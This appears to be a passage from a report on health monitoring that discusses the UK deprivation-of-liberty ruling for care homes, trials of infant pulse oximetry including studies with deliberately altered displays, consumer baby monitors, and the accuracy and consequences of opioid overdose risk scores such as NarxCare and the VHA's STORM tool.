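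In June 2026 the Supreme Court replaced that test with a broader assessment. According to *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026), courts must now consider the type, duration, effects and manner of all the restrictions together, and ask how close they come to confinement in a prison cell. A person living in her own home as she wishes is less likely to be considered deprived of liberty. The new definition applied immediately across the UK (Department of Health and Social Care, *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty*, 2026).

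The judges called it a "fairly limited" restriction to lock a care home's doors to stop residents who cannot look after themselves from wandering into the street. This could weaken the case for using tags to give residents more freedom. A home that locks its doors is now less likely to need legal authorization for depriving residents of their liberty, so it has less legal reason to try tags and open doors instead.

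The court now accepts a form of consent from people without capacity, but a resident must be aware of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her situation and show that she accepts it. If she objects, and the circumstances otherwise amount to detention, a court will usually find a deprivation of liberty. Kelly and colleagues add that acquiescence counts for less when sedatives could be suppressing objections, and that nobody should infer consent when her feelings are in serious doubt.

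This approach works poorly with hidden sensors. A resident who does not know about the radar in her room cannot object to it, and her calm does not show that she accepts it. She may object only when a sensor alerts staff and they stop her at the door. The door sensor's log could then support her objection, since it would record every attempt to leave, although some residents try a door out of habit or confusion.

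*P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports on a case in which a person's objections to a curfew helped to show that they were being deprived of their liberty. It also argues that judges in the Court of Protection, which hears cases about people who lack mental capacity, often reveal too little about how they reach such decisions.

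A person whom a court finds not to be deprived of liberty still has a right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) discusses a judgment about what that right requires for twin sisters in this position. If a resident cannot decide for herself whether to wear a tag, staff must still make a best interests decision, even if she is free to walk out of the door.

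## Oxygen monitors for infants in hospital and at home

In several trials, researchers have changed what infants' oxygen monitors display without changing the infants' condition. Such experiments are rarely possible with monitors, and these trials provide some of the clearest evidence that a single displayed number can lead doctors to keep patients in hospital. The monitors are simple electronic devices and don't use AI. A doctor reads a percentage, compares it with a cut-off and decides whether the baby needs oxygen or can go home.

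### Pulse oximetry and bronchiolitis

A pulse oximeter wraps around a finger, toe or foot and shines red and infrared light through the skin. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than blood that does not. The device compares how the two beams vary with each heartbeat to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries carrying oxygen. Cunningham, Rodriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Bronchiolitis of Infancy Discharge Study (BIDS)*, treat a saturation of 94% or more as normal.

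About one reading in three from a typical hospital oximeter differs from a laboratory measurement of the same blood by more than two or three percentage points. A baby whose monitor shows 91% may be at 89% or 93%, and the error grows when the baby kicks. *Using a Quality Improvement Initiative to Decrease Oxygen Toxicity* mentions that accuracy also varies with skin colour. Oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin.

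That error matters most in bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways that mainly affects children in their first year. They cough, breathe hard, feed badly and often have low oxygen. Most recover without specific treatment, so hospitals mainly help with feeding, clear the nose and give oxygen to those who need it. Bronchiolitis is the most common reason for children to be in hospital in the United States, at a cost of $980 million in 2016, according to *Cost-effectiveness of Intermittent vs Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in Infants Hospitalized* (Moretti, Jegathisawaran and colleagues, 2022).

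Guidelines have differed on how much oxygen is enough. American paediatricians accept a saturation of 90%. In England, the 2015 guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended oxygen for children who stayed below 92%, according to NIHR's *Less stringent target oxygen levels for acute bronchiolitis are safe and effective*. The guideline also advised keeping children in hospital until they had stayed above 92% without extra oxygen for four hours, including a period of sleep. In 2021, NICE lowered its oxygen threshold to 90% for most babies over six weeks old.

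Doctors' decisions follow the oxygen reading closely. *Food intake during the previous 24 h*, an observational study of 171 infants with bronchiolitis, reports that 11 of the 15 infants with readings below 95% went into hospital, compared with 6 of the other 156. But infants with low readings are often sicker in other ways, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the reading from the effect of the illness.

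### Raising the displayed reading by three points

*Effect of Oximetry on Hospitalization in Bronchiolitis* (Schuh, Freedman and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of the oximeter reading separately from that of the illness. Between 2008 and 2013, the trial recruited 213 infants aged four weeks to twelve months at a children's emergency department in Toronto. All were otherwise healthy, had mild to moderate bronchiolitis and had a true saturation of at least 88%. The double-blind trial randomly assigned about half to an oximeter that displayed the true reading and the rest to one that displayed a value three percentage points too high.

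Within 72 hours, 44 of the 108 infants with true readings (41%) were hospitalized, compared with 26 of the 105 with raised readings (25%), a difference of 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 28.4). Hospitalization meant admission to a ward or more than six hours of active hospital care. Random assignment made the two groups about equally ill on average, so apart from chance, the displayed readings account for the difference. Nearly four in ten of the hospitalizations in the group with true readings would probably not have happened if the monitor had shown readings three points higher.

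Doctors in both groups could examine the baby, watch her breathe and ask how she was feeding. They still admitted a quarter of the infants whose displayed oxygen readings were higher than the true values, so they were not relying on the reading alone. But changing the reading by about the device's ordinary error had a large effect on admissions, as if someone had moved the doctors' decision threshold without telling them.

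The trial partly rules out the possibility that the raised readings only delayed admission, because an infant who went home and came back for admission within 72 hours still counted as hospitalized. Unscheduled medical visits for bronchiolitis were also less common with raised readings (15 of 105, or 14.3%) than with unaltered ones (23 of 108, or 21.3%), though chance could explain the difference. By a standard calculation, these figures are compatible with a rate anywhere from 17 percentage points lower to 3 points higher with raised readings. Schuh and colleagues also found no significant difference in oxygen use in the emergency department, length of stay there or how far doctors agreed with the decision to discharge.

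A trial of 213 infants provides very little evidence about rare, serious harm. Even if none of the 105 infants with raised readings had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been nearly 3%. If sending more infants home doubled the risk of a life-threatening collapse from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 infants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The results also apply only to otherwise healthy infants with fairly mild illness, so they don't justify ignoring a low reading in a baby with heart disease.

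Schuh and colleagues concluded that oxygen saturation should not be the only factor in the decision to admit. The trial supports this but does not show which extra admissions were unnecessary. Some of the infants admitted on true readings may have benefited from a night of help with feeding, even if they would have recovered at home.

### A lower oxygen target

A larger British trial tested the treatment threshold. Cunningham, Rodriguez and colleagues recruited 615 infants aged six weeks to twelve months at eight children's hospitals, according to the limbic, an Australian medical news site. All the infants received oxygen when their monitor displayed an oxygen saturation below 94%. Half had ordinary monitors, and the others had monitors that showed 94% when the measured value was 90%. The second group therefore had a target of 90% in effect, although staff thought they were following the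 same rule for all the infants.

The main outcome was how long the cough lasted. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the two targets as equivalent if the confidence interval for the difference stayed within two days in either direction. The median was 15 days in both groups. *Bronchiolitis of Infancy Discharge Study (BIDS)* reports an estimated difference of one day, with a confidence interval of −1 to 2 days, so the trial only just met this standard.

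Cough is an odd measure for a target that mainly determines how long a baby stays on oxygen, so the trial's other results matter more here. *Oxygen saturation targets in infants with bronchiolitis (BIDS)*, the trial's main paper, reports that infants with the lower target went home about ten hours sooner (a median of 41 hours, against 51) and fed properly again a little earlier. NIHR, the public body that funded the trial, concluded that the lower target was as safe and effective as the higher ones and would save the health service money.

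Neither trial can settle whether several days of mildly low oxygen affect a child's later development, because cough, return visits and length of stay would not reveal a small effect on learning at age seven. A doctor who prefers 94% for this reason may be acting rationally, but the same concern would apply to the many infants whose oxygen dips unmonitored at home.

### The dispute over altered monitors

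Altering a medical display is troubling because doctors owe each patient care based on the best information they have. In these trials, doctors made decisions about sick babies using a number that someone else knew could be wrong. Parents may agree to a study without fully understanding that it could mislead their child's doctor. Staff might also react slightly later to an infant who got worse than they would have with an unaltered monitor.

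The main argument for altering the displayed readings is that an open trial could not have answered the question. If doctors had known that a reading of 94% meant 91%, they would have treated it as 91%. Schuh and colleagues also limited the danger by excluding infants with oxygen saturation below 88%, so no monitor could make a very low starting value look reassuring.

The best-known dispute was about a different group, extremely premature babies. SUPPORT, an American trial published in 2010, used altered oximeters to compare oxygen saturation targets of 85–89% and 91–95%. More babies died with the lower target (19.9%, against 16.2%), though fewer survivors developed severe eye disease. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the consent forms had not properly described the foreseeable risks. Many bioethicists and the leaders of the National Institutes of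 Health defended the trial, while others supported the office's criticism.

Both targets in SUPPORT fell within the range doctors already used, so its defenders argued that the babies faced no more risk than they would have outside the trial. Critics replied that a baby's chance of death or blindness could still depend on the assigned target, and that parents deserved to know this. The deaths also show why nobody should apply a lower target meant for sturdy six-month-olds to babies born at 25 weeks.

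### Checking every four hours

A hospital can check an infant's oxygen level less often instead of changing the oxygen threshold. A continuous monitor records every brief dip, and these are very common. *Frequency, Timing, Risk Factors, and Outcomes of Desaturation in Infants* describes 239 infants with bronchiolitis whose oxygen was normal at first. In 165 (69%), it later fell below 90% at least once. Of 39 infants who had gone home, 22 had major dips there, and dips were as frequent at home as in hospital.

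A baby's oxygen level might dip for one minute ten times a day and recover each time without help. A continuous monitor would detect all ten dips, while a nurse who checked every four hours would have about a 4% chance of seeing any of them that day. If staff give oxygen or postpone discharge after each dip they detect, a continuously monitored baby could stay in hospital longer than an equally healthy baby who is checked every four hours.

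This is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient. The reading is correct, so a better sensor would not solve the problem and could make it worse by detecting more dips.

Mahant, Wahi and colleagues (2021), in *Intermittent vs Continuous Pulse Oximetry in Hospitalized Infants With Stabilized Bronchiolitis*, tested whether less frequent checks would help. They randomly assigned 229 infants in Ontario to continuous monitoring or a check every four hours. Half the infants were under four months old. All had been stable for six hours, meaning that their oxygen needs and breathing rate had not risen and they took fewer than 70 breaths a minute. They could still be receiving a modest amount of oxygen.

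The infants with occasional checks did not go home sooner. Their median stay after joining the trial was 27.6 hours, compared with 25.4 hours for those on continuous monitors. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval runs from 1.9 hours shorter to 6.3 hours longer with occasional checks. This makes it unlikely that continuous monitoring keeps stable infants in hospital for many extra hours, an idea based largely on observational studies.

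Other results were also similar. Staff started oxygen for 4 of 114 infants checked occasionally and 9 of 115 monitored continuously. In the first group, one infant moved to intensive care and three returned to hospital; in the second, two moved to intensive care and four returned to hospital. As in Toronto, the trial was too small to compare rare harms. Parents in the two groups were about equally anxious and missed the same amount of work.

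Nurses preferred occasional checks, rating their satisfaction at 8.6 out of 10 against 7.1 for continuous monitoring. They knew which method each baby had, so their existing beliefs may have influenced some of the scores. Moretti and colleagues found that occasional checks cost 548 Canadian dollars less per family, including parents' lost work, but the interval around that figure was too wide to show a saving. The mean stay in their model was about an hour shorter with occasional checks, whereas the median stay was longer.

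A lower target got British infants home about ten hours sooner, while fewer checks made no difference in Ontario. The most likely explanation is that the Ontario hospitals already accepted 90%, and some accepted 88% during sleep, so staff had less reason to act on the dips that a continuous monitor revealed. The infants were also stable and close to going home, which left little time to save. If this is right, the cut-off restricts infants more than continuous measurement does.

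### Getting hospitals to stop

The case for fewer continuous monitors therefore rests mainly on noise, nurses' time and the lack of any demonstrated benefit, and less on earlier discharge. *Association between clinician team structure and continuous pulse oximetry overuse among infants* (Kern‐Goldberger, Faerber and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 6.7 alarms an hour when staff monitor infants contrary to guidelines and 0.5 an hour when they follow them, a difference of about 150 alarms a day for each infant.

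Three sets of national guidelines discourage continuous monitoring of infants with bronchiolitis who are not receiving oxygen, but many hospitals do it anyway. In a study of 56 hospitals, the proportion of such infants on continuous monitors ranged from 2% to 92%, and differences between the hospitals' patients did not explain the range. Staff told researchers that they lacked clear instructions about when to stop monitoring, and that it had become normal on their wards.

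*Assessment of Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in Infants With Bronchiolitis*, a study in a children's emergency department, warns that staff who rely too much on a continuous monitor may also examine babies less often. That could leave a baby less safe, since the monitor cannot show that she is too tired to feed.

Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, leads the Eliminating Monitor Overuse trial, which tests how to reduce unneeded continuous oxygen monitoring. Earlier trials had already compared outcomes with and without continuous monitoring, so this one, unlike the Melbourne withdrawal of bed alarms, was mainly designed to find out whether staff would keep to a new practice. Bonafide and his colleagues had first tried education and feedback in six hospitals, where the average rate of unneeded monitoring fell from 53% to 23%. *Sustainment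 of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (Faerber, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) followed those hospitals after the programme stopped, because staff often return to old habits.

For the full trial, observers at 50 hospitals recorded whether infants who were not receiving oxygen were on continuous monitors. Bonafide (2024), in *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, reports that 54% were. The researchers then randomly assigned 38 hospitals to one of two programmes. Both included teaching sessions and regular reports on each ward's rate of monitoring. Observers who found a baby on an unneeded monitor could also ask the baby's doctor or nurse, without blame, why it was on. Hospitals in the more intensive programme also added guidance to their electronic records on when to switch to occasional checks.

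During the programmes the rate fell from 54% to 30%, an adjusted drop of 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 28). Every hospital received teaching and feedback, so the trial has no untreated group to show how far rates would have fallen anyway. The researchers also excluded hospitals with low starting rates, and rates at the rest might have been somewhat lower on a second count by chance alone. Still, those effects would have to be very large to explain a drop of this size.

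Teaching and feedback then stopped everywhere, but the electronic guidance stayed on in the hospitals that had it. Kern‐Goldberger and colleagues found a rate of 29.1% across the active phase and this later phase combined, with about half of the observations from each. Since the rate in the active phase was 30%, the later rate must have been roughly 28%. Hospitals as a whole therefore seem to have kept the improvement for at least several months after the teaching ended.

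The combined figure does not show whether the electronic guidance helped, which was the trial's main question. The researchers posted results to the public trial registry in February 2026, according to Syfrah, a website that copies registry entries. When Kern‐Goldberger and colleagues published their analysis that August, they cited the trial's protocol and statistical plan but no paper on its main results.

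The researchers examined whether unneeded monitoring varied with the doctor's seniority. They expected more of it from trainees, who had less experience and might worry more about safety. Instead, it was more common when a senior doctor was directly responsible for the baby's orders (36.0%, against 30.7% for trainees, after adjustment). Trainees may have fewer fixed habits, or nurses may find it easier to suggest to them that a monitor could come off. Doctors were not randomly assigned, so differences between wards could also explain the result.

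The trial also counts the opposite mistake, high-risk infants who should be on a continuous monitor but are not. This safeguard is sensible because a hospital that judged its staff only on how few monitors they used could leave a very sick baby without one.

### Monitors for the nursery

Many parents now put an oximeter on a healthy baby at home. The best-known is a fabric sock made by Owlet, a Utah company. It measures pulse and oxygen and sends the readings to a base station and a phone. The base station sounds an alarm if a reading leaves the set range.

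Bonafide was an early critic of these products. In a 2017 *JAMA* article, he and two colleagues warned that there was no evidence that consumer monitors saved healthy infants' lives, and that the monitors could cause overdiagnosis. A family could end up in the emergency department after a brief, harmless dip in the baby's oxygen level. A doctor who cannot be certain the alarm was false may then order blood tests or keep the baby overnight, where a hospital monitor may well detect another dip.

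Oxygen dips are common among infants with bronchiolitis, which gives this worry some support. More than half of those at home had a major dip that their parents would not have known about without a monitor. Healthy infants have fewer dips, but a monitor worn every night for months has many chances to record one.

Accuracy was a further problem. In 2018 Bonafide and other colleagues compared two consumer monitors with a hospital oximeter on 30 infants in Philadelphia. Owlet's sock detected low oxygen inconsistently. Baby Vida never detected it, and also showed falsely low pulse rates, so it might have frightened a parent whose baby had a healthy pulse or reassured one whose baby had low oxygen. These were early models, so the results may not apply to current ones.

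In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Owlet that its Smart Sock was a medical device and that the company was selling it without authorization. Owlet stopped selling the sock in the United States and said it would apply for authorization. It also said the FDA had not identified any safety problem. In 2023, the FDA cleared BabySat, a prescription version for infants under a doctor's care, and then authorized the Dream Sock, which parents can buy without a prescription for healthy infants aged 1 to 18 months.

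This addresses part of the criticism, since the company had to give the FDA evidence that the devices measure what it claims, but it does not show that the devices prevent deaths. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents not to use home monitors to reduce the risk of sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep.

Other companies sell similar products without going through this process. In September 2025 the FDA warned parents not to use infant monitors that are marketed as measuring vital signs but lack its authorization. An inaccurate monitor can lead parents to take a healthy baby to hospital, or to delay getting help for a baby who is struggling to breathe.

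Suppose that 1,000 healthy infants each wear a monitor for six months, that each has three needless alarms, and that parents respond to one alarm in 50 by going to the emergency department. That makes 3,000 alarms and 60 needless visits. In the United States, about one infant in 1,000 dies suddenly and unexpectedly in the first year, so this group would likely have at most one such death. Most people would gladly accept 60 needless visits if monitors reliably prevented that death, but the visits bring the infants no benefit if monitors prevent none. Whether the monitors are worth using depends far more on whether they save lives than on how often they give needless alarms.

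### Reassurance for parents

Parents may want a monitor even if it saves no lives. In a company analysis published in 2017, most parents who answered Owlet's survey said they slept better and felt less anxious with its sock monitor. A parent who used to get up every hour to check that her baby was breathing could benefit greatly, and parents care for a baby more safely when they are rested.

The survey had no comparison group, though, and parents tend to sleep better as a baby gets older. The respondents had also bought a monitor and kept using it, so they were likely to think well of it. Parents frightened by false alarms in the first week might have returned the sock and never seen the survey.

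In the randomized Ontario trial, continuous monitoring had no noticeable effect on parents' anxiety. Parents of infants on continuous monitors had an average anxiety score of 2.8, compared with 2.9 for parents of infants who were checked occasionally, a difference easily explained by chance. But the trial took place in hospital, where nurses were nearby to interpret the readings, and a parent alone at home at night doesn't have that help.

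A trial could settle much of this by offering monitors to half of a large group of new parents and following both halves for a year. It would need to record the parents' sleep and anxiety as well as the infants' emergency visits, blood tests and nights in hospital. If it measured only the effects on parents, a monitor that calmed most of them could look like a success even if it led to repeated, unnecessary tests for a few babies.

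### Who consents for an infant

A baby has no earlier wishes to consult, unlike an older woman with dementia, who may have said years ago whether she would accept a tracking tag. A baby also cannot refuse a monitor in any way that her parents could reliably tell from ordinary crying, so they decide for her. Moretti and colleagues write that all patients in the Ontario trial gave written informed consent, but they must mean the parents, since the patients were at most two years old.

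Parents who choose a monitor for use at home get most of the reassurance from it, but the baby goes through any blood tests and nights in hospital that result. The parents also experience fear and miss work. Nearly all of them are trying to protect their child, but a parent can sincerely believe that a monitor is for the baby's sake when it mainly relieves the parent's own worry. Relieving that worry can still be a good reason to buy one, provided that the parent doesn't then ask for tests the baby doesn't need.

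Doctors can help by discussing alarms with parents before the first one sounds. They could explain that brief dips are common, and that a baby who is pink, feeding and breathing easily is probably well whatever the monitor shows. They also need to explain that a baby who is blue, limp or struggling to breathe needs emergency help even if the reading is normal. Parents who know both are much better prepared to consent to using the device.

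In hospital, staff have more of the power. A parent who wants to hold her baby without wires may not know that guidelines support taking the monitor off, and one who finds the screen comforting may be alarmed when a nurse removes the monitor. The Eliminating Monitor Overuse programme gave staff points to make when parents asked about monitoring.

Monitoring takes less freedom from infants than from older patients, who may lose the chance to go for a walk or live alone. For an infant, it can still lead to a night away from home, disturbed sleep, difficult feeding or a needle in the arm. Independence starts to matter when a child can move about by herself, at around the upper age limit of the Dream Sock's authorization.

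## Overdose risk scores and access to pain treatment

An overdose risk score compares an adult's prescription record with the records of people who died of overdoses. American doctors and pharmacists see these scores when they decide whether to supply opioids, strong painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. The number of people in the United States on long-term opioid treatment fell from 5.6 million in 2015 to about 4.2 million in 2023, according to *24.3% downtrend in US long-term opioid therapy* from Becker's Behavioral Health.

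Opioids can kill by stopping breathing, and the danger rises with the dose. But a patient who suddenly stops getting them may go into withdrawal or live with severe pain. A score that predicts only overdose deaths does not account for either harm.

### From prescription records to a score

US states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases to which pharmacies report the opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs they dispense. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), turns a patient's records from these databases into graphs and scores. More than 20 states and five of the six largest pharmacy chains use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*. Some counts are much higher, such as the 52 of 54 programmes in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, but they may include states that use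 the company only to run their database.

Bamboo Health's user manual, *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), explains how Narx Scores are calculated. The three scores rank a patient's exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants against that of other people in the state's database. Someone who has only ever taken sedatives still gets a narcotic score above zero, because the company wants to remind doctors that combining the two is dangerous.

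The Overdose Risk Score is a separate number from 000 to 999, meant to show how likely the patient is to die of an unintentional overdose. The version in the manual uses logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of an event from several inputs. All nine inputs come from the database. The total opioid dose over the past year has the most weight, roughly 25–30%. Other inputs include the number of pharmacies and prescribers the patient has used and the amount of sedatives. Depression, lung disease and earlier overdoses have no effect on the score because the database doesn't record them.

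Treating opioid addiction with buprenorphine or methadone can raise a patient's score even though it lowers the risk of death, because both drugs are opioids and add to the total dose. Bamboo Health also describes a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year, and acknowledges that he may attend a clinic with many doctors or have to rely on emergency departments.

Doctors may see the scores beside a patient's height, weight and allergies (Buonora et al., 2023). Sources differ on what the scores mean. Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, a leaflet for patients on Florida's health department website, says that a lower Overdose Risk Score generally goes with a lower risk of overdose. Texas PMP's tutorial *Overdose Risk Score* says that the risk of death doubles about every 100 points. Bamboo Health now denies that the score predicts whether a patient will die of an overdose. But a doctor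 who sees a score of 650 will surely take it as a warning about the future, since it would otherwise be of little use to her.

### How accurate the scores are

Bamboo Health developed the score by comparing more than 5,000 people who died of an overdose in a Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016 with about 500,000 patients who had not. The score had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 81%. The company then tested it on about 400 deaths in another state between 2017 and 2023. Sensitivity was 63%, but specificity dropped to 41%, so the score flagged 59% of the people who had not died of an overdose. Flagging the same share of patients at random would have identified 59% of the deaths, so the score did barely better than chance.

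More than half of the people who died in the second state had scores below 200, the lowest band. The odds of death were 1.6 times as high for patients who scored between 400 and 499 as for those in the lowest band. They would have been at least four times as high if risk doubled every 100 points. Bamboo Health points out that the sample was small and that illicit opioids, which pharmacies don't report, had become a much larger cause of death. It offers a second version of the score that it says performs better.

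The manual also gives a precision of 75% for the original data. With a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 81%, precision is that high only if half of all patients die of an overdose. If one patient in 1,000 dies of an overdose, 0.3% of flagged patients will die of one, though the manual could lead a reader to think that three in four will.

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the score from its published inputs, using California's prescription database and a set of insurance claims. The precision of their models ranged from 1% to 32%. They suggest that Bamboo Health may have used undisclosed inputs or data processing, or that its test may have been flawed.

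A simpler explanation is that the outcomes they predicted were much rarer than one in two. In the California data, the outcome was starting treatment for opioid addiction, which about 1% of patients did. In the insurance data, it was opioid-related harm, which about 11% of patients had. At those rates, NarxCare's published sensitivity and specificity would give precisions of about 3% and 27%. The failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a hidden ingredient, but it shows how misleading the 75% figure is.

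Outside studies have been fairly small. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found three public evaluations of the Overdose Risk Score, all using patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, but only about as good as simpler warning signs. None of the studies checked whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients. A Bamboo Health press release (2021) publicized a study that found NarxCare effective as an "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". That study compared Narx Scores with a World Health Organization screening tool for substance use, so it did not test whether the scores predict deaths.

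Epic, which makes medical records software, has a different opioid score that flags far fewer people. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* describes a test of this score on 704,764 patients. Of the 2,362 who overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid addiction within a year, the score had flagged 185. About 7% of flagged patients had one of these outcomes, about 20 times the average rate. But a doctor who assumed unflagged patients were safe would have missed more than nine in ten of those who came to harm.

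### Refusals and dismissals

Researchers have not measured what doctors do differently when they see a NarxCare score, so it is unknown whether showing the score reduces prescribing or how many patients lose treatment because of it. McElfresh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had clinically evaluated the Overdose Risk Score. A 2025 review, *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, still reported no evidence that NarxCare was safe or reduced overdose deaths.

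Patients have reported being refused painkillers because of their scores. Wang and colleagues describe a growing number of such reports, especially from marginalized communities, and the journalist Maia Szalavitz collected several for *Wired* in 2021. These accounts are good reason to investigate, but they cannot establish how common refusals are or whether a doctor would have prescribed the drug after seeing the list of prescriptions without the score.

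The evidence about the databases themselves is somewhat better. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which some clinicians used prescription records to justify refusing treatment or discharging patients from their practice. However, long-term opioid treatment already usually ended without a gradual reduction, and state policies to make doctors consult the databases more do not appear to have made this much more common.

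Bamboo Health tells clinicians not to use its information as the "sole justification" for giving or refusing a drug. This is a weak safeguard because an uneasy doctor can nearly always find a second reason. The company's guidance has also been inconsistent. McElfresh and colleagues found that its marketing presented the score as a way of raising awareness, but its user guides recommended specific actions for different score ranges.

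Refusing to treat a patient can raise her risk score. Suppose a woman's doctor drops her, and she gets one prescription from an urgent care clinic, another from a hospital and a third from a new doctor, each filled at a different pharmacy. Her record now resembles that of someone collecting drugs to misuse, so her score may rise even though she takes no more than before. A higher score gives the next doctor more reason to turn her away.

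### When a lower dose leads to more harm

A doctor who worries about a high score may taper the patient's opioids, reducing the dose in steps. This could prevent an overdose, since lower doses are less dangerous, but it could also cause one. A patient in pain or withdrawal may buy illicit drugs of unknown strength, and once her body is used to less, a dose she used to tolerate can kill her. She may also become suicidal, and if she kills herself, a count of unintentional overdose deaths would not include her.

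The best-known study of these dangers, by Alicia Agnoli and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, appeared in *JAMA* in August 2021. They analysed insurance claims for 113,618 adults who had taken a stable opioid dose equivalent to at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day for a year, and counted a reduction of 15% or more as tapering. Physician's Weekly reports that patients had 9.3 overdose events per 100 person-years after tapering, compared with 5.5 without tapering (adjusted rate ratio 1.68, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 1.85). The rates for mental health crises were 7.6 and 3.3 (ratio 2.28, 1.96 to 2.65).

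Tapering may not have caused all of these large differences. Psychiatric News Alert's *Opioid Tapering Associated With Increased Risks of Overdose, Mental Health Crises* (2021) notes that the tapered patients started on higher doses and had higher rates of earlier overdose, drug use disorder, depression and anxiety. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for differences they could measure, but insurance claims do not record why a doctor lowered a dose. If the doctor lowered it because the patient had started taking extra pills, the danger came before the taper. UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) explains that the overdose figure also includes alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal, and withdrawal is a direct effect of cutting the dose.

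Fenton, Magnan, Agnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, dealt with some of these problems by comparing patients with themselves before and after tapering. They followed 19,377 of the tapered patients into the second year after their doses first dropped. Overdoses, not counting alcohol or withdrawal events, rose from 2.0 to 2.8 per 100 person-years (adjusted ratio 1.40, 1.22 to 1.61), although the researchers had expected them to fall. Mental health crises rose by about half.

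This comparison controls for differences between patients that stay constant, such as sex or a long history of depression. But patients could enter the study only after a year on a stable dose, so the period before the taper was probably unusually calm. Patients who had stopped opioids completely by the second year had no clear increase in overdoses (ratio 0.86, 0.62 to 1.20), but the rate nearly doubled among those whose dose had returned to about its old level. Doses that go down and up again may therefore be more dangerous than low ones, although patients who manage to stop are probably healthier in other ways too. The federal public health agency's prescribing guideline (CDC, 2022) cites a similar study, in which stopping for at least three months was associated with about half the risk of overdose and a variable dose with a higher risk.

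Other studies disagree about overdoses. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* covered 415,123 episodes of stable treatment and found a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide with tapering, but no significant difference with abrupt discontinuation. This is puzzling if the harm comes from losing the drug. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a study from British Columbia, found no link between tapering and overdose in patients without a diagnosed opioid addiction. About 70% of the patients took less than 50 milligrams a day, so they had smaller doses to reduce.

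Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, even found a benefit from tapering. They studied 12,866 patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system with a programme to support safer prescribing. All had only recently begun long-term treatment at higher doses. Those who started to taper within three months had about half the overdose rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.52, 0.33 to 0.82). Only 75 patients overdosed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But it makes sense that reducing a dose early, with support, would be safer than reducing one that a patient has depended on for years.

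The most convincing evidence about the effects of losing opioid treatment comes from patients whose doctor stopped practising, for example through retirement or death, because the doctor's departure has little to do with any one patient's condition. Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?* describes a study, led by Adrienne Sabety, that compared 48,079 such patients with an equal number whose doctor stayed. Mental health crises and hospital visits increased for several months, but overdoses and deaths did not change significantly. Some of the patients must have found another prescriber, so the average effect would be smaller than the effect of actually losing treatment.

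The evidence that losing opioids harms mental health is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes overdoses. Little evidence suggests that cutting the dose of a patient who has been stable for years makes her safer. The formula for the decision threshold assumes that acting reduces the harm, so if tapering raises a patient's risk of overdose, no score can justify tapering to prevent one. In Fenton and colleagues' study, patients on the highest doses, who would tend to have high scores, had the largest increases in both overdoses and mental health crises.

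### Team reviews for veterans

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which cares for former members of the US armed forces, responds differently to its score. AHRQ's *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022) reports that veterans have overdoses and suicide-related events at about twice the rate of the general population. STORM estimates a patient's chance of either in the next year from VHA medical records, including diagnoses, earlier overdoses and emergency visits. Because STORM covers suicidal acts as well as overdoses, a suicide attempt by a patient who has lost her painkillers counts as a bad outcome, but untreated pain does not.

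The dashboard shows the factors that raise a patient's risk and lists measures that might reduce it. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* mentions pain treatments other than opioids, a suicide safety plan, and naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. In March 2018 the VHA ordered its hospitals to review every patient in the top 1% of predicted risk. A team with expertise in the patient's main risk factors does the review and considers whether the treatment plan should change.

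The VHA then tested wider use of these reviews in a stepped-wedge randomized trial. All 140 of its medical centres began by reviewing the top 1%, then switched to the top 5% at one of two randomly assigned dates in 2019. The trial included 44,042 patients between those two cut-offs, with a predicted risk of roughly 6% to 17%, and compared them before and after their centre switched.

The share of patients who received a review rose from 4.2% to 29.8%. Serious events such as overdoses, falls and suicide attempts did not change significantly over about four months. But the odds of death from any cause were 22% lower under the wider mandate (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94).

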